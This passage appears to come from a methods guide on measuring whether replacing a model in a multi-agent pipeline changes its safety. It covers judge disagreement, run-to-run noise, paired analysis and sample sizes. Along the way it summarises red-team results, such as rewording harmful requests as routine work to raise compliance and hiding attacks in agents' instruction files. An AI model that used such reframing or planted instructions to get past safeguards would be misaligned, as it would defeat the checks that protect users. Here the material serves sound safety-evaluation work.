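A gap of 0.6 points between judges on a five-point scale explains a quarter of the variance because the importance scores were bunched closely together. Two equal groups with averages 0.6 apart are each 0.3 from the overall average, which adds 0.3² = 0.09 to the variance. If that is a quarter of the total, the total variance is about 0.36 and the standard deviation is about 0.6 points, the same size as the gap.

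The judge's identity mattered less on the other scales. For tractability, the largest factor was whether the judge saw the dataset descriptions, which explained 15.8% of the variance, compared with 4.6% for the judge's identity. Judges rated hypotheses as easier to test without the descriptions (3.94 on average) than with them (3.36). For novelty, the judge's identity was the largest factor, explaining 6.0% of the variance.

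This experiment measured the quality of hypotheses, not safety, and no human experts checked the ratings. It also doesn't show that the judge influences a pipeline's behaviour more than the other roles do, because replacing the judge changes only the scores, while replacing the filter or the generator changes the hypotheses. Replacing the filter could make little difference, since both filters chose from the same 200 pairs that the ranking program had already picked.

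Ghazanfari and colleagues conclude that absolute scores depend on the judge but that the ranking of hypotheses is stable. Their evidence for stability is that 159 of the 160 hypotheses moved by no more than two points on any scale across the four judging conditions. That standard is generous, because two points can take a hypothesis from the middle of a five-point scale to the top. When the two judges worked from the text alone, their importance scores had a correlation of 0.35, which is hard to reconcile with a nearly identical ranking.

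The most useful result for safety testers may be that the judges gave the same importance score to 63% of hypotheses when they had the descriptions, up from 37% without them. A safety judge should likewise get the tool calls and the final permissions table, since the executor's closing message may leave out the important part.

### One set of outputs, three judges

Liu and colleagues ran a direct test with a safety outcome. Their main judge, GPT-4o-mini, labelled each executor's output as compliance, refusal or ambiguous. They then gave 898 of the stored outputs to two more judges. The table shows the share of each executor's outputs that each judge labelled as compliance.

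| Executor | GPT-4o-mini as judge | Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 47.7% | 19.5% | 25.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.7% | 5.3% | 7.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29.3% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 45.2% | 26.7% | 33.6% |

When the Gemini executor replaces the GPT one, compliance falls by 18.4 points according to the GPT judge and by 2.8 according to the Claude judge, but rises by 1.2 according to the Gemini judge. These figures average over all of the study's conditions, including some with no planner, so they don't isolate the effect of a swap within a pipeline. But all three judges scored the same outputs, so the disagreement comes entirely from the judges. It doesn't seem to come from judges favouring models from their own family, because the GPT judge was much harsher on GPT's outputs than the other judges were.

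The usual measure of agreement here is Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The GPT and Claude judges agreed on 68.2% of outputs. They would agree on about 50% by chance, so their kappa was 0.36, where 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.51 for GPT and Gemini and 0.56 for Claude and Gemini. Liu and colleagues call this moderate agreement, which seems fair, but it is poor support for a two-point safety margin.

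One of the study's contrasts depended on which model judged the outputs. For the GPT executor, rewording harmful requests as routine work raised compliance by 26.7 points according to the GPT judge and 23.3 according to the Gemini judge. According to the Claude judge, compliance fell by 3.3 points, a difference that chance could easily explain. The same outputs therefore show a large violation of the rewording relation under two judges and no clear violation under the third.

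These figures come from a single run of each scenario, so they are noisy. The DeepSeek executor had three runs per scenario, and its rise was between 13.3 and 15.6 points under every judge. Liu and colleagues say that the exact rates vary by judge but the ordering of their conditions stays the same. That looks right for DeepSeek, but the GPT result is an exception.

Two human annotators also labeled 20 outputs to check the main judge. On the 14 where the annotators agreed on a clear answer, the judge was right 12 times (86%), and a simple keyword search was right 50% of the time. The judge's result is compatible with a true accuracy from about 60% to 96%. In a second sample of 20 outputs, the judge disagreed with the human labels five times, each time counting an output as compliance when the model had given guidance without carrying out the task.

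### How to keep the judge from deciding the result

It is often best to judge the result without a model. If the permissions table shows whether the attacker got in, a short script can check it and apply the same test whichever executor produced the result.

If the test needs a model as a judge, the tester should fix that model's version, prompt and settings before the first run. The judge should preferably not be one of the models taking part in the swap. *MUSE* (2026), a platform for safety testing, selected its judge after comparing GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 on 190 conversation turns. The two agreed on 83.7% of them, but GPT-4o found compliance in 12.1% and GPT-5.2 in only 4.7%. *MUSE* chose GPT-5.2, partly because GPT-4o was already serving as both the attacker and one of the targets, and partly because GPT-5.2 was more conservative about calling an attack successful. The second reason is weaker,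 because a judge that reports fewer successful attacks may be missing some.

The tester can also blind the judge, as *Safety Under Scaffolding* did, and shuffle the two sets of outputs together, although the judge may still recognize a model by its writing style.

The next step is to have every judge score the outputs of every configuration. This takes little extra work because the pipeline doesn't have to run again. The tester computes the swap effect separately for each judge and reports all of the results. If the effects from three judges are 8, 9 and 11 points, they differ in size but all indicate that B is worse. If they are 9, 1 and −3, the test hasn't established anything about B yet.

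Judges can agree and still be wrong, because they can make the same mistake. Zheng and colleagues recommend using different model families to generate, run and judge the tests, which makes shared mistakes less likely. People have to label some of the runs to find the mistakes that remain.

The labelled sample needs to include runs from both configurations, because the judge's errors on A say little about its errors on B. It should also include runs that all the judges called safe. Looking only at disagreements would miss any attack that fooled every judge. Since unsafe runs are rare, the tester can label a larger share of the flagged ones and weight the results to compensate. With estimates of s and f for each configuration, the formula for the measured rate gives a corrected one:

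Y = (M − f) / (s − f)

For B in the example with uneven mistakes, the corrected rate is (21.4 − 12) / (90 − 12), or 12%, and the false eight-point effect disappears. The correction's accuracy depends on the labels used to calculate it. If people check 100 safe runs and find that the judge wrongly flagged five, its actual false-alarm rate could plausibly be from 2% to 11%. That range is wider than a two-point margin, so the tester has to include this uncertainty in the final result.

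Deliberately swapping in a worse model is another useful way to check the test itself. Bhardwaj adapts mutation testing, in which the tester makes a known change to an agent, such as downgrading its model, and sees whether the test suite detects it. For a safety test, the tester could use an executor with its safety training removed. If the measured unsafe rate barely changes, either the scenarios give the executor no opportunity to do harm or the judge can't recognise harm.

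The team should also decide in advance what to do when judges disagree. One reasonable rule is to accept a swap only if it stays within the margin under every judge, reject it if it exceeds the margin under every judge, and otherwise call the result inconclusive. In Bhardwaj's procedure, a person reviews inconclusive results. Here, that person should start with the runs on which the judges disagreed.

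## How is a model's effect told apart from run-to-run variation?

In the invented office example, 24 of 200 runs ended unsafely with A as executor and 42 of 200 with B. Before attributing the difference to B, the tester needs to know how much the count varies between sets of 200 runs with the same executor.

### Where the variation comes from

The most familiar source of run-to-run variation is sampling, the random choice of each token. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, using five random seeds at each temperature. At temperature 1.0, changing the seed changed the decision (refuse, partly comply or comply) on 13% to 24% of prompts, depending on the model. At temperature 0, where the software always takes the most probable token, the decision still changed on 5% to 12% of prompts.

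Some of the remaining variation comes from rounding. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A model server processes requests in batches, and the make-up of a batch can change that order. If two tokens are almost equally probable, the rounding difference can change which one is chosen. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports that only 12% to 58% of responses repeated exactly from run to run, even though the software always took the most probable token. The safety verdicts changed in only 1.0% to 4.3% of cases, and the changes nearly cancelled out in the totals.

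Tools also add variation, since a search can return different results and a slow server can push a run past its time limit. *ARIA* (2026), a system for testing car infotainment screens, repeated six scenarios five times each. Most of the variation came from runs that ran out of retries or steps before reaching a verdict.

The judge can also give the same run different labels. *AURA-Eval* (2026) had three model judges label 243 samples three times each at temperature 0, and their labels matched their own earlier ones 86.6% to 98.8% of the time. A tester can measure this inconsistency by judging stored runs again, without rerunning the pipeline. Averaging over many runs reduces the effect of these random errors, but not of a judge's consistent bias against one model.

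### How a small difference grows

An agent's output becomes part of the input for its next step, so one different token can change everything after it. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) gives an example from two runs of the same model at temperature 0, where the task was to change the Paginator class in Django, a web framework. The first 93 tokens were identical. Then one run continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code".

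In the first run, the model guessed which file held the class and searched only there. The guess was right, but the model inserted the new code in the wrong place and failed. In the second run, it searched the whole directory, read more of the code and succeeded. The two runs' opening sentences, neither of them a mistake, led to different tool calls, which returned different text for the model to read.

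Most runs separate early. For one model in the study, the median first difference was at token 5 at temperature 1.0 and token 56 at temperature 0. Bjarnason and colleagues therefore expect longer tasks to vary more, which seems plausible, although they didn't compare short tasks with long ones.

In a pipeline, small differences between runs can also spread from one model to the next. In the office example, planner A might write "find the matching ticket" in one run and "check that a matching ticket exists" in the next. The second wording is almost an instruction to catch the fraud. If a tester happened to run executor B with the first wording and executor A with the second, they would blame B for a difference caused by chance variation in the planner's output.

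### How much do identical runs differ?

Bjarnason and colleagues measured run-to-run variation on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that ask an agent to fix real software bugs. They tested three models in two scaffolds at two temperatures and ran each of the 12 setups ten times, for 60,000 task attempts in total. Depending on the setup, the best and worst of the ten scores were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart, and the standard deviation was 0.7 to 1.8 points.

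Setting the temperature to 0 didn't reduce run-to-run variation in any setup. Standard deviations at that setting ranged from 1.0 to 1.8 points, and three of the six were above 1.5. But it lowered DeepSWE-preview's success rate from 31.4% to 20.4% in one scaffold. A tester who sets the temperature to 0 to reduce noise may therefore be testing a noticeably different system from the one in use.

These figures are for task success, and safety outcomes could vary more or less from run to run. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026), which hides attacks in the instruction files that coding agents use, ran the same 60 attack cases three times with GPT-5.4 in the Codex scaffold. The attacks succeeded in 25, 25 and 29 cases, so the unsafe rate ranged from 42% to 48% even though no model was replaced.

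The two runs with 25 successes each differed in which cases succeeded. The cases fall into six groups of ten, and the successes by group were 5, 4, 3, 2, 7 and 4 in the first run and 7, 4, 2, 6, 5 and 1 in the second, so at least 12 of the 60 cases must have had a different outcome. Anyone who looked only at the fourth group would have seen the unsafe rate triple.

### Same-model reruns as the null comparison

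A same-model rerun shows how much disagreement to expect when the swap effect is zero. Suppose a scenario ends unsafely with probability 0.3. Two identical runs disagree if the first is unsafe and the second safe, or the other way round, which happens with probability

0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42

So if A and B disagree on 42% of such scenarios, that is evidence of a swap effect only if it exceeds the disagreement that reruns produce.

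The tester needs reruns of B as well as A, because one model's results may vary more between runs than the other's. Suppose B lowers the probability from 0.3 to 0.1. A run of A and a run of B then disagree 34% of the time, which is less often than two runs of A do, even though the swap made the scenario much safer. Two runs of B disagree 18% of the time. The average for the two models' reruns is 30%, so the swap adds four percentage points of disagreement.

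In general, if the unsafe probabilities are p and q, the extra disagreement is (p − q)². Disagreement is therefore a poor measure of a swap's effect, because a 20-point change in the unsafe rate adds only four points of disagreement, and the squared difference doesn't show which model is safer. Comparing unsafe rates is better, with the reruns used to estimate the noise.

Reruns can also test the analysis. The tester randomly divides repeated runs of (A, A) into two batches, pretends one batch came from B, and calculates a swap effect. If the 95% interval is correct, only about one such comparison in 20 should appear to show a real effect. Jarmak cites an experiment in which Reimers and Gurevych compared single scores from identical systems and found "significant" differences in up to 26% of comparisons.

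The reruns have to use the same service as the original runs. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) reports an average quality score of 67.3 over five runs of a self-hosted copy of GLM-5.1, with a standard deviation of 0.9. The same model reached through OpenRouter scored 60.6. Treating the two setups as one configuration would make run-to-run variation look several times larger than it is.

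### The paired analysis

Some scenarios are much more dangerous than others, whichever model is the executor. A paired analysis removes most of this shared difficulty by comparing A and B on the same scenario. It has four steps:

1. For each scenario, calculate the share of unsafe runs with A and the share with B.
2. Subtract A's share from B's to get one difference per scenario.
3. Average the differences. This is the swap effect.
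4. Calculate the standard deviation of the differences and divide it by the square root of the number of scenarios. This is the standard error, and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way.

Here is one way the 24 and 42 unsafe runs could be spread over the 40 scenarios, with five runs of each scenario per configuration:

| Number of scenarios | Unsafe runs with A | Unsafe runs with B | Difference in each scenario |
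|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | −20 points |
| 2 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | +40 points |
| 4 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | +100 points |

The average difference is still 9 points. The differences have a standard deviation of 33 points, so the standard error is 33/√40, or 5.2 points. The 95% interval, from −1.5 to 19.5 points, includes zero, so the test hasn't shown that B would be less safe across scenarios of this kind. Nearly all of the apparent harm comes from four scenarios, and another set of 40 might contain as few as one like them or as many as eight.

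A formula shows where this uncertainty comes from. With S scenarios and R runs of each scenario per configuration, the variance of the measured swap effect (the square of its standard error) is

(1/S) × [v_between + 2·v_within/R]

v_between is the variance of the true swap effect from one scenario to another. It would be zero if B raised the unsafe probability by nine points in every scenario, and it is large if B does terribly on a few scenarios and well on the rest. v_within is the variance between repeated runs of one scenario with the same configuration, averaged over scenarios and both configurations. A scenario with unsafe probability p has a run-to-run variance of p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half. The factor of 2 is there because A's runs and B's runs both add noise.

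To estimate v_within, the tester calculates p(1 − p) from the observed share in each scenario, multiplies by R/(R − 1) to correct for the small number of runs, and averages the results. In the example this gives 0.050, so the run noise in the brackets is 2 × 0.050/5 = 0.020. Subtracting this from the variance of the observed differences, 0.109, leaves 0.089 for v_between. The formula then gives 0.109/40 = 0.0027, whose square root is the same 5.2 points.

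*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) applies two other paired tests to repeated agent runs. McNemar's test compares how many tasks changed from unreliable to fully reliable with how many changed the other way. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks tasks by the size of the change in their number of successes, which reduces the influence of very large changes. This makes it a useful check here, where a few large differences dominate. But neither test gives an effect in percentage points that a team can compare with its margin δ.

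### What goes wrong when every run counts as independent

If a tester ignores the scenarios and compares 24 of 200 with 42 of 200, the standard formula for two independent percentages gives a standard error of 3.7 points and an interval from 1.8 to 16.2 points. The interval excludes zero, so the same data now appear to prove that B is worse.

Counting the 200 runs per configuration as 200 independent pieces of evidence is a mistake, because they cover only 40 scenarios. When B fails all five runs of one scenario, the last four failures mostly confirm that this scenario is hard for B and add very little information about how B would handle a different one.

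Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the size of this error for single scores. They ran 16 models on 99 short programming problems, five times each with two prompts. The intervals from pooled runs were typically about half as wide as they should have been for predicting performance on new problems, and were about twice as wide as necessary for performance on those same 99 problems.

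If the office pipeline's team cares only about these 40 scenarios, differences between scenarios are no longer a source of uncertainty, and v_between drops out of the formula. The standard error falls to 2.2 points and the interval becomes 4.6 to 13.4. B is clearly worse on these 40 scenarios, but the evidence doesn't yet show that it would be worse on new ones. The narrower interval is right when the release requirement is a fixed list of scenarios. The wider one is right for most safety questions, because attackers aren't limited to the scenarios in the test set.

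### Flaky scenarios

Software engineers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails when nobody has changed the code. According to Bhardwaj, flaky tests account for 2% to 16% of test failures in large software projects. Tests of agents are flaky far more often, and the flakiness tends to be concentrated in certain scenarios.

When Podivilov and colleagues ran their self-hosted model five times on 32 test cases, 15 cases passed every time, one failed every time and 16 had mixed results. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) repeated 50 professional tasks five times with each of five agents. Depending on the agent, 18% to 46% of the tasks moved between pass, partial credit and fail. The rest barely moved. In a larger set of 87 tasks for one agent, scores on the median task had a standard deviation of 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared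 with 0.350 on the tasks that changed category.

Newer models still vary from run to run. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, Sediqin and colleagues found that 27% to 42% of tasks had both passing and failing runs. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 43 tasks in its recorded runs, but on 21 of those tasks at least one of its five runs failed.

These studies measured task success, but Larsen found that variation in refusals was also concentrated in certain prompts. Decisions on prompts asking for copyrighted text were much less stable than decisions on other harmful prompts. For 89% of the copyright prompts, fewer than 16 of 20 runs gave the same decision. Larsen suggests that decisions vary more when it is unclear whether a request is harmful. If so, results will vary more between runs in a test with many borderline scenarios than in one with obvious attacks.

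Setting aside scenarios whose results vary between runs, as an engineer might do with a flaky software test, would discard real safety failures. A scenario with a 25% unsafe rate gives an attacker who can retry it a good chance of eventually succeeding. *V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, accounts for this by also reporting the chance that at least one of several runs causes harm. For example, if one of four recorded runs was harmful, two of them picked at random will include it half the time.

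Flaky scenarios can also mislead a tester who picks out the worst results after seeing them. When Sediqin and colleagues reran their tasks, those that had originally passed tended to score lower and those that had originally failed tended to score higher, while the overall average hardly moved. In Jarmak's example of five coding tasks, one setup led another by 0.054, entirely because of a 0.300 advantage on a single task. After three new runs of each setup, the advantage on that task was zero and the overall lead was 0.0035. A scenario that looks newly dangerous after a swap therefore needs fresh runs of both configurations before anyone draws a conclusion.

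### What repetition can and cannot buy

The variance formula sets a limit on what more runs can achieve, because R divides only the v_within term. For the 40 scenarios in the example, the standard errors would be:

| Runs per scenario in each configuration | Standard error of the swap effect |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 points |
| 5 | 5.2 points |
| 20 | 4.8 points |
| Unlimited | 4.7 points |

Going from one run to five helps a lot, but going from five to 20 quadruples the cost for an improvement of less than half a point. Even with unlimited runs, the 95% interval would still include zero. Only more scenarios would reduce the remaining uncertainty. (The best balance between runs and scenarios depends on their costs and the size of the effect that matters.)

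Zhou and colleagues found an even tighter limit on how much repeated runs help. Compared with a single run, unlimited repetition would narrow the interval around a model's score by 14% for the median model and by 23% at most, because about 80% of the problems had the same result in all five runs, which left little run noise to average away. They used a temperature of 0.3 and tasks with a single reply, so repetition could help more with an agent that takes dozens of steps.

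Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found across many benchmarks and pairs of models that run noise was usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions, so averaging repeated runs made smaller differences detectable. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a typical pair of models has to differ by about 11 points to reach statistical significance without pairing or averaging. With both, a difference of 2 to 4 points is enough.

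The two results are compatible because Zhou and colleagues studied the score of one model, while Wang studied the difference between two. Subtracting the scores removes the difficulty that the models share, so run noise makes up more of the remaining variation. Wang's result applies more directly to a swap test, which is a paired comparison, but it depends on similar questions being hard for similar models. If B has a specific weakness, such as trusting any email that cites a ticket number, v_between will be large and extra repetitions will soon add little.

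Estimating v_within requires at least two runs per scenario. With only one, the tester can still calculate an interval from the paired differences, but if it is wide, can't tell whether to add runs or scenarios.

### Taking turns

All of these calculations assume that conditions stay the same while the test runs. Suppose the tester runs every scenario with A on Monday and with B on Thursday. On Wednesday, the provider updates the planner, and the update raises the unsafe rate by four points with either executor. The tester would then measure a true swap effect of nine points as 13. More runs on the same schedule would reduce the random variation but not the four-point error.

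In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. They ran each of three agents 52 times with GLM-5.3 Flash, then did the same with the larger GLM-5.3. The larger model's average score was higher by 7.1 standard errors, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. But they ran the two models on different days, and the standard error doesn't account for changes in a hosted model's builds, load or routing, which they warn can happen at any time.

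Some evidence suggests that conditions can shift between tests of the same configuration. Sediqin and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave unstable results on 25% of 87 tasks in one set of runs. In another set, covering 50 of those tasks, the share was 46%. They treat this as sampling variation, but the first set's rate would give about 13 unstable tasks out of 50 rather than 23, which is a large difference to attribute to chance.

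Interleaving the configurations fixes this. Feng and colleagues interleaved theirs on a large scale, scheduling the first run of every combination of task, model and scaffold before any second run. In a swap test, the tester can go further by running each scenario with A and B close together, in random order. If the planner changes halfway through, the change affects about half of A's runs and half of B's, so the four extra points cancel out when the tester subtracts one result from the other.

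Interleaving can't cancel a change that affects only one of the models being compared. If the provider updates B halfway through the test, the measured effect is an average over two versions of B and may not describe either. The tester should calculate the swap effect separately for each round and, if the effect jumps between rounds, check the logged model versions. If a version did change, it is cleanest to restart the comparison with the new version.

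## How many runs, scenarios and swaps are needed?

The test of the office pipeline used 400 runs over 40 scenarios and still couldn't show whether executor B would be less safe on new scenarios. Given its noise, the test could reliably detect only a swap effect of about 15 percentage points or more, and the measured effect was nine points. A short calculation could have revealed this limit in advance.

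### The basic calculation

Suppose a tester runs a whole benchmark n times with each of two configurations, and the score of a single run has a standard deviation of σ. The difference between the two average scores then has a standard error of σ√(2/n).

To keep false alarms to 5%, the tester counts a difference as real only if it is larger than 1.96 standard errors. A true difference of exactly that size would pass only half the time, because the measured value is as likely to land below the true one as above it. To pass 80% of the time, the true difference δ has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

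δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ√(2/n)

Solving for n gives

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ²

Bjarnason and colleagues found a median σ of 1.5 points on their 500 software tasks. For a two-point difference, the formula gives 2 × 7.84 × 2.25/4 = 8.8, so each configuration needs nine full runs, or 4,500 task attempts. For a one-point difference it gives 35.3, so each configuration needs 36 runs, or 18,000 attempts. These run counts match those in Bjarnason and colleagues' power analysis.

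The 80% is the test's power, so the test misses one real effect in five. Raising it to 90% replaces 0.84 with 1.28 and requires about a third more runs, which may be worthwhile when the missed effect would be a safety failure.

Small tests can miss differences between agents or rank the weaker agent higher. In their flight-delay experiment, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared every set of three runs from one agent with every set of three from another using the same model. The weaker agent came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. They estimate that detecting the effect of changing the model required about 21 runs per configuration, while detecting differences between agents on the same model required 39 to 113.

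They also warn against basing a test's sample size on a gap already seen in the data, since the gaps that testers notice tend to be larger than the true ones.

### Detecting a rise from 10% to 15%

For a single run with unsafe rate p, the variance is p(1 − p). To tell two rates apart, p₁ and p₂, the number of independent runs per configuration is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/δ²

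For a rise from 10% to 15%, this is 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275)/0.05², or about 680 runs per configuration.

Those runs are independent only if each one uses a different scenario. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike repeated runs of one scenario are. A repeat is as informative as a new scenario when ρ = 0 and adds nothing when ρ = 1. With m runs per scenario, the tester must multiply the number of runs by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For example, the total triples with five runs per scenario and ρ = 0.5.

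Pairing the configurations on the same scenarios lowers the number again. The size of the reduction depends on how closely the scenarios that are dangerous under A match those that are dangerous under B. The figures in the table are rounded and based on an assumed ρ of 0.5.

| Design | Scenarios per configuration | Runs per configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Different scenarios for A and B, one run each | 680 | 680 |
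| Different scenarios, five runs each | 410 | 2,050 |
| Same scenarios, five runs each, correlation 0.5 between A and B | 240 | 1,200 |
| Same scenarios, five runs each, correlation 0.8 | 137 | 685 |
| Same scenarios, one run each, correlation 0.5 | 510 | 510 |

Real values of ρ can be worse than 0.5. Zhou and colleagues measured 0.59 to 0.95 on short programming problems. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) tested models that edit programs on 36 tasks, running each task 13 times, and reported design effects from 2.4 to 12.4. At 12.4, the 13 repeats of a task gave about as much information as one independent run. The study's original power calculation counted pairs of runs and did not address whether 36 tasks were enough.

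Scenarios can also resemble one another. Miller (2024) looked at a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error. In the office pipeline, 40 rewordings of the same fraudulent email would be closer to one scenario than to 40.

Given the variances in the invented office data and five runs per scenario, detecting a nine-point effect takes about 106 scenarios, more than twice as many as the tester had.

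### New scenarios or more repeats?

In Miller's example with 198 questions, using ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. By the same formula, unlimited answers per question would lower it only to 6.6, while ten times as many questions with one answer each would lower it to 4.2.

New scenarios therefore beat repeats when they cost the same, but they rarely do, because somebody has to write each scenario and check that the harm is really possible. Zhou and colleagues derive the best number of repeats from the two costs. Adapted to a swap test with two configurations, their rule is

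R = √[(cost of a scenario/cost of a run) × (v_within/v_between)]

using the two variances from the formula for the swap effect's standard error. In the office data, v_within is 0.050 and v_between is 0.089. If a scenario costs as much as ten runs, the best R is 2.4. If it costs as much as 80 runs, the best R is 6.7, and if it costs less than about two runs, the tester should never repeat anything except to measure the noise.

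Getting R slightly wrong makes little difference. *AgentFairBench* (2026), which tests whether agents discriminate in decisions such as hiring, calculates a 97% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect with either 50 sets of matched cases and two repeats (100 calls per condition) or 36 sets and three repeats (108 calls).

Getting the variances wrong matters much more. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) measured how scores on a set of games changed over 27 independent series of scaffold revisions. With one run at each end of a series, the smallest average change it could detect was about 6.4 points. Unlimited repeats would lower that to 5.9 points under one assumption about the run noise and to 2.1 under another. Evaluating every version ten times instead of once would have cost about $145,000 more, a lot to spend before knowing which assumption is right.

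A small pilot can settle this. Zhou and colleagues recommend two or three runs per problem, which is enough to estimate both variances for a single model. For a swap test, the pilot has to include at least one swapped configuration, because v_between measures how much the swap effect varies.

More repeats make sense when the tester wants to know which particular scenarios are dangerous. For one small model, Larsen found that a single reply matched the majority decision of 20 replies on 92.5% of harmful prompts, and three replies matched it on 95%.

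### Harms too rare to see

Suppose all n independent runs of the office pipeline are safe. If the true unsafe rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The bound is about 1.5% after 200 safe runs and 0.1% after 3,000.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this to published safety tests. A 520-prompt test has a 59% chance of missing a harm that occurs once in a thousand runs. Getting that chance below 5% takes about 2,995 prompts, more than were in any of the eight test suites Kaur examined.

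A low unsafe rate for the swapped configuration also limits how much the swap can have raised that rate. If (A, B) is unsafe in less than 0.1% of runs, the swap can't have added more than 0.1 percentage points, because the reference's unsafe rate can't be below zero.

Once failures appear, comparing two low failure rates takes far more runs than bounding one. Kaur calculates that telling 1% from 0.5% takes 4,670 prompts per model. Telling 0.2% from 0.1% takes about 23,500 independent runs per configuration, according to the formula for comparing two rates.

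These figures all assume a new scenario for each run. If the tester gets 3,000 clean runs by running 40 scenarios 75 times each, the 0.1% bound holds only for those 40. Even if 7% of all similar scenarios ended in harm every time, a sample of 40 would still have a one-in-twenty chance of containing none of them.

A tester who can't run thousands of scenarios can try to make the harm more common, for example by having an attacker adapt to the pipeline's replies. Kaur describes a hypothetical attack campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. The campaign is therefore nine times as likely to fail against an acceptable model as against an unsafe one. With ordinary prompts, it would take about 4,400 results, all without harm, to give equally strong evidence that the harm rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%.

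The campaign counts as one trial even if it contains a hundred messages, because each message depends on the replies to earlier ones. It can show that B is easier to break than A, but not how often B would cause harm in ordinary use.

### How many configurations?

Suppose the office pipeline gains a third role, a checker that can block the executor's actions, and the team has four candidate models, A to D. Three designs are common:

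| Design | Configurations | What it can estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One swap at a time | 10 | Nine swap effects, each with A in the other two roles |
| Orthogonal array | 16 | The average effect of each model in each role, if roles don't interact |
| Full factorial | 64 | Those averages and every interaction |

Swapping one role at a time, with three alternative models for each of three roles, takes 1 + 3 × 3 = 10 configurations, including the reference. This is the smallest design, and it addresses the most practical question, what happens if the team changes one model in its current pipeline. But all nine comparisons use the same reference. If the reference has unusually few unsafe runs by chance, all nine swaps will look harmful, so it should get more runs than each of the other configurations. A standard rule is √9, or three, times as many.

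The full factorial has 4³ = 64 configurations. Each run contributes to several comparisons, so the design is less wasteful than its size suggests. For example, to estimate the average effect of using B instead of A as the executor, the tester can compare all 16 configurations that have B in that role with all 16 that have A. Running all 64 is worthwhile mainly for measuring interactions, which take more runs to estimate precisely than swap effects of the same size.

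An orthogonal array is a subset of the full factorial in which, for any two roles, every pair of models appears equally often. Software testers use such arrays to find faults that appear only when two settings occur together. With three roles and four models, 16 configurations are enough for each pair to appear exactly once. In this example, each cell shows which model is the checker:

| | Executor A | Executor B | Executor C | Executor D |
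|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Planner A** | A | B | C | D |
| **Planner B** | B | C | D | A |
| **Planner C** | C | D | A | B |
| **Planner D** | D | A | B | C |

However, the array mixes up the effect of one role with the interaction between the other two. Suppose the checker makes no difference, but the pipeline is unsafe in 30% of runs when the same model is both planner and executor, and in 10% otherwise. The four same-model pairs lie on the table's diagonal, where the checkers are A, C, A and C. Configurations with A or C as the checker therefore average 20%, while those with B or D average 10%. A tester who assumed no interactions would conclude that A and C are bad checkers and replace them, without making the pipeline any safer.

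The array is still useful for finding dangerous pairs of models, since any such pair must appear in at least one of the 16 configurations. The tester then needs to run more configurations to find out whether the pair or the third model is responsible.

Some designs completely confound the effects of two roles. Liu and colleagues ran an extra experiment with four models, using each as both planner and executor in its own pipeline. Switching between these pipelines changes both roles at once, and they acknowledge that the four pairs can't separate the planner's effect from the executor's.

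### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean "equally safe"

A test can fail to find a difference because there isn't one or because the test is too small. Liu and colleagues' results include both cases. With 30 scenarios, they found no significant effect of rewording harmful requests as routine work after correcting for multiple comparisons. They then added 84 scenarios adapted from other benchmarks. With all 114, the rewording raised compliance by 16 to 24 points for three executors and by 0.3 points for the fourth, Claude.

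To show that two configurations are about equally safe, the tester needs an equivalence test. The usual one consists of two one-sided tests, one to rule out an increase as large as a set margin and the other to rule out a decrease that large.

For example, suppose the margin is two points and the measured swap effect is 0.5 points with a standard error of 0.8. The effect is (2 − 0.5)/0.8 = 1.9 standard errors below the upper limit and (0.5 + 2)/0.8 = 3.1 above the lower one. Both numbers exceed 1.645, the threshold for a one-sided test at the 5% level, so the configurations are equivalent within two points. If the standard error were 2 instead, the first number would be 0.75 and the test would be inconclusive.

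Checking whether the 90% interval lies entirely inside the margin gives the same answer more quickly. For Claude, Liu and colleagues give a 95% interval of −5.0 to 5.6 points, or a 90% interval of roughly −4.1 to 4.7. They call this "a precise null". The result would pass with a five-point margin but not a two-point one.

An effect can also be statistically significant but too small to matter. *Safety Under Scaffolding* set a margin of two points in advance and treated differences within it as negligible. Its ReAct scaffold lowered safety by 0.8 points. That drop was statistically significant, so it was probably real, but it was within the margin.

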